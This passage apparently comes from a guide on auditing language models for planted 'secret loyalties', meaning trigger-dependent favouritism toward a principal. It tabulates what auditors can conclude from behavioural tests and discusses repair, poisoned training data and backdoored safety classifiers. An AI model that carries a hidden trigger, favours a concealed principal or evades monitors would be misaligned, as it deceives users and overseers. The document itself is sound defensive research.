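Even a solid gap might be unrelated to the installed loyalty. According to the card, any covert behaviour is dormant without its trigger, so favouritism in routine business prompts fits poorly unless those prompts happened to contain the trigger. The auditor would have to find a change to the prompts that stops the favouritism, and would then need the answer from the model's makers to confirm that this was the planted behaviour.

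### What an auditor may write

The table assumes matched conversations, several substitutes for A, and the same tests on the base model.

| Result | What the auditor may write | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| No target behaviour in any cell | "We did not see the behaviour in these conversations", with the number of runs and an upper limit | other situations, names and styles of conversation |
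| Suspect and base models both show it when users escalate, at similar rates | "Safeguards fail under escalation, and we found no added effect of fine-tuning" | effects too small for the test |
| Suspect model exceeds its base for every name, only under escalation | "Fine-tuning increased the behaviour under escalation, whoever the user supported" | whether it was planted or a side effect |
| Suspect model exceeds its base for A alone, with calm and extreme users | "The model treats A differently from the other names tested" | whether the name, the topic or the benefit matters |
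| Suspect model exceeds its base for A alone, only under escalation | "The behaviour needed both escalation and A in our tests" | untested people who resemble A, and who caused it |
| Model confesses a loyalty but never acts on it | "The model made this claim, and we could not confirm it" | whether it invented the claim |

None of these results justifies the term "secret loyalty", because the model's replies can't show that somebody caused the behaviour on purpose. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as poisoned training files or records of who changed them. This caution matters most when the principal is a real person, who may know nothing about the model.

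The report should also state the affordance level. If the auditor knew the condition and the principal in advance, a positive result confirms a suspicion but doesn't show that the audit could have found the loyalty without that knowledge. A negative result at level 1 is very weak evidence against a conjunctive condition, because Lamerton and Roger's auditors found nothing at that level in models that certainly had one.

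### Repairing the right fault

If a model encourages every user who escalates, its developer needs a fix that works for every name. The developer could do more safety training on long, escalating conversations in which users support different people or nobody, or add a monitor that reads the whole conversation instead of only the last message. The developer should then repeat the tests with new names and new situations.

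A loyalty to one actor calls for an investigation as well as a repair. Training the model to refuse only the conversations that the auditor happened to find could leave the loyalty intact in others that trigger it, as adversarial training sometimes did with the sleeper agents. A safer course is to withdraw the model, find the data that caused the loyalty and retrain from a version saved before the model was trained on that data. Whether anyone can remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger is an open question in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*.

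The developer also has to check other models from the same pipeline, including the ones that monitor for misuse. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety classifier. It recommends that developers give nobody, including executives, unchecked access to the training pipeline.

Confusing the two faults can lead the developer to the wrong fix. If the auditor mistakes a general failure for loyalty to A, the developer may look for a saboteur who doesn't exist and add safeguards around A's name, while the model still encourages extreme supporters of B. If the auditor mistakes a loyalty for a general failure, extra safety training may improve the average results without changing how the model treats A's supporters, and whoever planted the loyalty still has access to the next model.
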